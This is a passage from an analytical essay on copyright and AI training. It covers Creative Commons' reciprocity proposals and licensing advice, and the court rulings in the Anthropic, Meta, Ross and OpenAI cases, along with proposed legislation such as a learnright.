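Credit is a harder problem. In May, CC rejected developers' claim that language models cannot credit their sources, and attributed the lack of credit to design choices. Hollich concedes in the slides that nobody can generally trace a particular answer back to particular works in the training data. CC is therefore working on a looser approach, called SourceConnection, to make the link between AI systems and their sources more transparent. Systems that look up documents before answering can already give proper credit.

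Progress has been slow. In *Introducing CC Signals* (2025), CC planned a first test release for November 2025, but it now expects public testing in early 2027. *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* reported in July 2026 that some participants had opposed the plan altogether and that even its supporters disagreed about the details. CC decided to begin with a few pilot collections, partly to limit the damage if it turns out to be wrong.

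### Which licence to choose meanwhile

For people picking a licence today, CC's advice is still to choose the most flexible one that meets their goals. CC reviewed that advice in September 2026, in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026), and found that it still held up. A restrictive licence may do little to stop AI developers, whose copying often needs no permission, but it does limit what other people can do. For example, a no-derivatives licence prevents a teacher from sharing a translation of a textbook, while a company whose training is fair use can ignore the licence. CC had already noticed people choosing restrictive licences. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large scientific publisher, now recommends CC BY-NC-ND, the most restrictive of the six CC licences.

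The question-and-answer page *CC License Guidance* says the only way to guarantee that a work is not used for AI at all is not to share it.

The advice is sound where a broad exception covers training. It is less convincing in the EU, where a noncommercial licence combined with a machine-readable opt-out does withhold permission for commercial training. The photographer in the example can't be sure that every company will obey, but she keeps a legal claim that she would have given away under CC BY. She has to weigh that benefit against the limits the extra restriction places on human users.

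### Enclosure from two sides

In October 2026 CC joined Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns for an open internet, in warning that AI has broken the bargain between websites and search engines. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) argue in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that websites used to let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors, but that crawlers now take far more pages for every visitor they send back.

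They call the AI companies' part in this "extractive enclosure". The companies sign exclusive deals for the best data, sue rivals who scrape it, lobby against having to disclose what they trained on, and sometimes disguise their crawlers to get past a site's restrictions. Publishers respond with "defensive enclosure", which includes blocking, lawsuits and restrictive licences. CC's May post adds paywalls to this list, such as the fees X introduced for access to its data, and points out that measures against AI crawlers also stop archivists who want to preserve the news and researchers who study social media.

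The word "enclosure" fits exclusive deals better than it fits scraping. An exclusive deal denies everyone else material they could previously have used. Scraping by itself takes nothing out of the commons, because copying a web page leaves the page where it was. It does harm indirectly, by burdening the servers of free collections and giving publishers a reason to close their sites. CC was still cautious in May, when it wrote of "early indications" that the commons may be shrinking. By October, Macpherson and Tumadóttir were calling the decline measurable.

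They propose principles for any remedy and want policymakers to step in where AI companies and rights holders won't change course themselves. A month earlier, CC's chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir, had set out the organisation's own principles in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026): people who share knowledge should have a say in how AI uses it, the law should strongly protect public-interest uses, and those who benefit from the commons should give something back. She also wrote that copyright alone cannot provide this balance.

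### Permission culture again?

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, rejected the last of those principles the next day. He welcomed CC's good faith, but objected that "openness and sharing are not transactions". In April he had also found CC inconsistent because it recommended only CC0 or CC BY for scientific data, which lets companies train on that data, while campaigning against such training elsewhere. Others in the movement have long shared this view of the commons. Flynn, who directs a programme on intellectual property and the public interest, describes CC's community as organised around an information commons "free to use for any purpose".

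Downes accepts some conditions, since he publishes his own site under CC BY-NC-SA. But those terms govern what people do with his writing and don't require them to pay him back. CC's idea of reciprocity goes further, and in one respect it resembles the "if value, then right" belief that *Free Culture* attacked. The 2025 draft tied a developer's contribution partly to its wealth. Without that belief, it is still possible to justify a charge that covers the cost of serving a million downloads, but difficult to justify one that rises with the developer's profits. A museum that imposed a profit-based charge on public-domain maps would be collecting rent on works that nobody owns.

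The opposite camp thinks CC is too timid. The Sharing Shift, a project of the Open Knowledge Foundation and the French research agency CNRS, wants "enforceable boundaries" so that the commons can grow without becoming "open terrain for extraction", and is prepared to use lawsuits as well as licences. It argues that AI has changed the balance of power between those who share and those who use what they share, so rules designed for the old balance now favour the more powerful side.

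CC's contract differs greatly from the permission culture that Lessig described, because readers, teachers and film-makers would still not need to ask permission, and developers would know the standard terms in advance. The difficulty is for users in the middle, such as a small company building a commercial tool for a minority language. It may not count as a public-interest user, and it can't afford the private deals that large developers can make. If CC draws the exemption narrowly, that company will need permission that it didn't need before.

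Whether the contract makes the commons more or less open also depends on what a collection would have done without it. An archive that was going to block every crawler would become more open by adopting the contract, while one that would have let anyone download everything would become less open. CC can't control which kinds of archive sign up, so its pilots will need to record what each collection allowed before.

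## What do artists and rights holders claim, and what have courts accepted?

Creative Commons works with people who want to share their work, but most of the writers, musicians and companies now suing AI developers never offered theirs for free. In October 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had quit Stability AI over its view that training is fair use, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Training. Its signatories call the unlicensed use of creative works for training a "major, unjust threat" to their creators' livelihoods and want it stopped. More than 10,000 people signed at the start, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, as did Universal Music Group, the largest record company.

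Opposition to "unlicensed" training can mean at least four things, and courts have treated them very differently.

| Claim | What a developer would have to do | Would a levy on AI companies satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ask first, and leave the work out if the owner refuses | No |
| Payment | Pay for the use, even if the owner has no right to refuse | Yes |
| Protection from competing output | Answer for AI works that take an author's readers, even if none copies her text | Only if it made up for the lost sales |
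| No pirated copies | Obtain every copy lawfully | No |

Campaigners often move between these claims. In January 2026, hundreds of artists backed Stealing Isn't Innovation, a campaign that accuses AI companies of theft but asks them for licensing deals. In an October 2026 brief in the litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance argues mainly that developers can already buy licences, through deals such as Amazon's with The New York Times, and that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use.

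### Artists and the companies that own their work

Any right to refuse AI training belongs to the copyright owner. If a singer's contract gives her recordings to a label, the label can usually license them for training even if she objects. Universal and Warner have both signed deals with Stability AI to develop tools for making music. Labels can earn money from such tools, but session musicians may lose work to them.

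Screenwriters are in a similar position. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Writers Guilds and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a brief against OpenAI. But film studios usually own the scripts that guild members write, so a consent rule would give the studios the veto. The writers would have to win their share through their union contracts.

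Books are different because publishers generally don't hold the right to license them for AI training, as Meta found when it discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. Individual authors hold that right, and no organisation licenses it on their behalf. A consent rule would therefore give many authors real control, but developers would have to negotiate thousands of licences separately.

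Creators also disagree among themselves. According to Hendrix, the film-maker Ken Burns joined briefs for the plaintiffs, while the writer Kevin Kelly and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. joined briefs for OpenAI and Microsoft. Authors Alliance, a group of writers who favour wide access to their work, also supports the defendants.

### Anthropic's library

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. Its chief executive wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring them lawfully. The company later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It planned to keep the files forever and used some of them for training.

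The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that training on their books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the original works. He held that scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced each paper copy with a more convenient digital one. But he held that Anthropic had no right to stock a permanent library with pirated copies.

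Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. He still found the training fair, partly because the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. A developer whose chatbot recites passages to the public can't count on the same result. Alsup also doubted that a developer could excuse piracy by training on a book immediately and then deleting it, but he left that question open because Anthropic had kept pirated books it no longer planned to train on (passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, 2025).

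Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The number of books covered is far below seven million because many of the downloads were duplicates and only books registered with the Copyright Office in time qualified. Lawyers' fees of about $101.5 million, reported in Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*, leave roughly $2,900 a book before other costs. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

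The authors got this money because Anthropic had pirated their books. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought a used copy of each one, scanned it and trained on it without owing the author anything, since authors earn no royalties on second-hand sales. A ban on piracy is the easiest of the four claims to defend, and Lessig assumed that developers had lawful access, but developers can comply with such a ban by buying cheap used copies.

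### A flood of biographies

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a case that thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, had brought against Meta. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), but wrote that such copying would probably be illegal in most cases. His reason was market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm an author's market by flooding it with competing works.

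Chhabria's main example is biography. Suppose a little-known biography of Lyndon Johnson sells 3,000 copies a year. A company copies it, along with thousands of other biographies, to train a model, and people use the model to produce hundreds of cheap new biographies of Johnson. None of them repeats a sentence of the original, but its sales fall to 1,000 a year. (The sales figures are invented.) The new books would not infringe the original's copyright, but Chhabria focuses on the copy the company made for training. The company needs a legal defense for that copy, and fair use usually fails if copying of that kind would substantially damage the market for the originals.

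Chhabria expected Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson to survive competition from AI books, but not the market for lesser-known biographies. He worried most about new writers, writing that AI books could prevent "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed" (quoted in Publishers Weekly, *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*).

The thirteen authors lost because they had barely mentioned dilution and had offered no evidence of it. They argued instead that Llama could repeat snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument because Llama could not reproduce enough text to matter, and the second because he held that authors are not entitled to the market for AI training licences. His ruling binds only those thirteen. His comments on dilution were not needed to decide the case, so other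 judges are free to ignore them.

He was closer to the artists on payment. When a fair use defence fails, he wrote, the developer will often have to buy a licence, and will only have to stop using the work if it can't or won't pay. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. Meta had forecast revenue from generative AI of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years.

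### Should lost sales count?

Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing books. Chhabria replied that no pupil can write countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

EFF and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, object that competition is not infringement. A biographer owns her sentences, but not Lyndon Johnson's life or the market for books about him. This is a good defence of the people who publish new biographies, but a weaker one of the AI company, which copied her whole book and is asking the court to excuse it. But courts don't count every lost sale when they decide whether copying was fair. The Supreme Court has said that if a hostile review quotes a novel and ruins its sales, that harm doesn't count, because the review doesn't replace the novel. Anyone who relies on dilution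 has to explain why sales lost to books that copy nothing should count when sales lost to the review don't.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory, filed a brief in the OpenAI case that supports neither side. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that individual rights are a poor fit for a collective harm. The Johnson example supports his argument, because if the company had left that one biography out of its training data, the model would write almost as well and the author would lose the same sales. Chhabria's answer is to ask what would happen if everybody could copy in this way, rather than what one act of copying did. That may be enough to defeat a fair use defence, but it doesn't show how much any particular author has lost, which a court would need to know to compensate her.

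In his 2023 interview with Patel, Lessig compared AI's effect to what happened in photography, where professionals survived but many left. He openly acknowledged this loss, and copyright has never guaranteed anyone a career. But unlike a cheap camera, an image generator was trained on copies of professionals' pictures. Beginners, whom Chhabria worried about, also have little reason to find the comparison reassuring.

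There is some evidence that AI is already reducing creators' incomes. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI. Such surveys tend to attract people with a grievance. Hui, Reshef and Zhou avoided that problem by studying records from an online freelance marketplace, and found that monthly earnings in the most exposed kinds of writing work fell by about 5% after the release of ChatGPT. Both findings concern lost commissions, while dilution as Chhabria describes it concerns lost sales of the copied works. They also don't show that unlicensed training caused the losses, since a translator would lose the same work to an equally good model whose developer had licensed every book.

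### A rival to Westlaw

An appeals court issued the ruling that worries developers most. It concerned Ross Intelligence's legal search tool, which gave lawyers passages from court opinions, as TechSpot explained in *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial …* (2026). Nobody owns those opinions, but Ross had trained the tool with material based on Westlaw's headnotes, case summaries that Thomson Reuters had refused to license. Ross got the material through another company, LegalEase.

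In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas reversed his earlier view and held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, the ABA Journal reported. The Third Circuit Court of Appeals upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters had argued that Ross shared its purpose of helping researchers find the law and sold its product as a cheaper replacement for Westlaw, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted …*.

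Rights holders see this ruling as a precedent for chatbots, as Madigan (2026) argues for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, as Law360 noted in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross had copied from one competitor to build a substitute for that competitor's product, whereas a general chatbot learns from millions of sources and does many unrelated things. The ruling is most dangerous for the developer of a product that does the same job as the work it copied, such as a chatbot that summarises the day's news.

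Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises a different part of the decision. When an idea can be put in only a few ways, copyright is not supposed to protect the wording, since owning the words would mean owning the idea. Authors Alliance thinks the court misapplied this rule to the headnotes. The criticism matters for free culture because many headnotes closely follow judges' opinions, which are in the public domain.

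### The New York cases

The largest dispute is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild and The New York Times brought two of them in 2023. The news publishers and other plaintiffs assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Both sides have asked Stein to rule without a trial. He accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November 2026, and the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported on 24 November that the parties had filed their last arguments. The court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

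OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000, which suggests that ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles word for word in ordinary use. The finding doesn't address the publishers' objection to retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up articles and uses them to write its answer (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). A reader who gets the news that way may never visit the newspaper's site, even if the chatbot copies none of its sentences.

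Stein may give lost licence fees more weight than Chhabria did. If training is fair use, nobody owes a fee for it, so courts are wary of treating an unpaid fee as proof of harm. But Stein must follow a 1994 appeals ruling against Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles. The appeals court counted the lost fees because publishers already had a workable way to sell permission. The Copyright Alliance relies on that case and points to the growing number of AI deals. Sag replies that many of those deals are payments for access to material or to end litigation, and that licensing on the scale of the internet is impossible.

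The Justice Department took OpenAI's side on 1 September. It urged Stein to treat training as highly transformative and to judge it separately from any infringing output, as Sag explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026). It also warned that paid licensing would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage, according to Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026). This is an industrial policy argument that applies to any cost foreign rivals escape. The filing surprised key government agencies, Fischer and Flynn reported in *Scoop* (2026). Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) welcomes the conclusion but says this Justice Department has no credibility.

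Courts abroad have concentrated on whether a model contains copies. In November 2025, a Munich court held in GEMA v. OpenAI that a model contains copies of song lyrics if it has memorised them and repeats them in answer to simple prompts, and that the European mining exception doesn't cover such copies. A week earlier, in Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London had held that an image model that stores no pictures is not an "infringing copy". Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. In Like Company v. Google, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the mining exception covers training and whether a chatbot infringes a publisher's rights by displaying text that resembles the publisher's articles. In ANI v. OpenAI, an Indian news agency asked the Delhi High Court whether OpenAI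 could store its reports and use them for training.

### Congress and the learnright

Congress could settle the American dispute by statute. The bipartisan TRAIN Act would let copyright owners see training records to find out whether a developer had used their work. Three other proposals would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). In March the White House asked Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts, but to consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

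Malone, Pasquale and Ting propose a learnright, a separate right over AI training, which would go further. Courts would no longer have to decide whether a model's weights contain a copy. Anthropic would have needed licences for the second-hand books it scanned as well as for the pirated ones. People could still read and learn as they do now, so the proposal avoids the overreach that Lessig described in *Free Culture*.

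Lessig's objection to "if value, then right" applies to a learnright. By his reasoning, the value of books to AI companies is no reason to give their owners a new right. Supporters of a learnright would have to show that people need it as an incentive to create. They have a plausible case for future work in fields where AI is cutting incomes, such as translation and illustration. The case is much weaker for existing works because, as Lessig argued in *Eldred*, no reward can encourage someone to write a book that is already written. Supporters could still defend a learnright over existing books on the separate ground that it is fair to their authors.

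Congress would also have to decide how far a learnright should resemble copyright. If it arose automatically, lasted for the author's life plus seventy years and passed to publishers by contract, it would share most of the features of copyright that Lessig wanted to reform. Congress could instead limit it to registered works, let it expire after fourteen years and guarantee authors a share that no contract could take away. Owners could still refuse to license a competitor, as Thomson Reuters refused Ross. If Congress removed that right to refuse and set the price by law, the learnright would become a compulsory licence.
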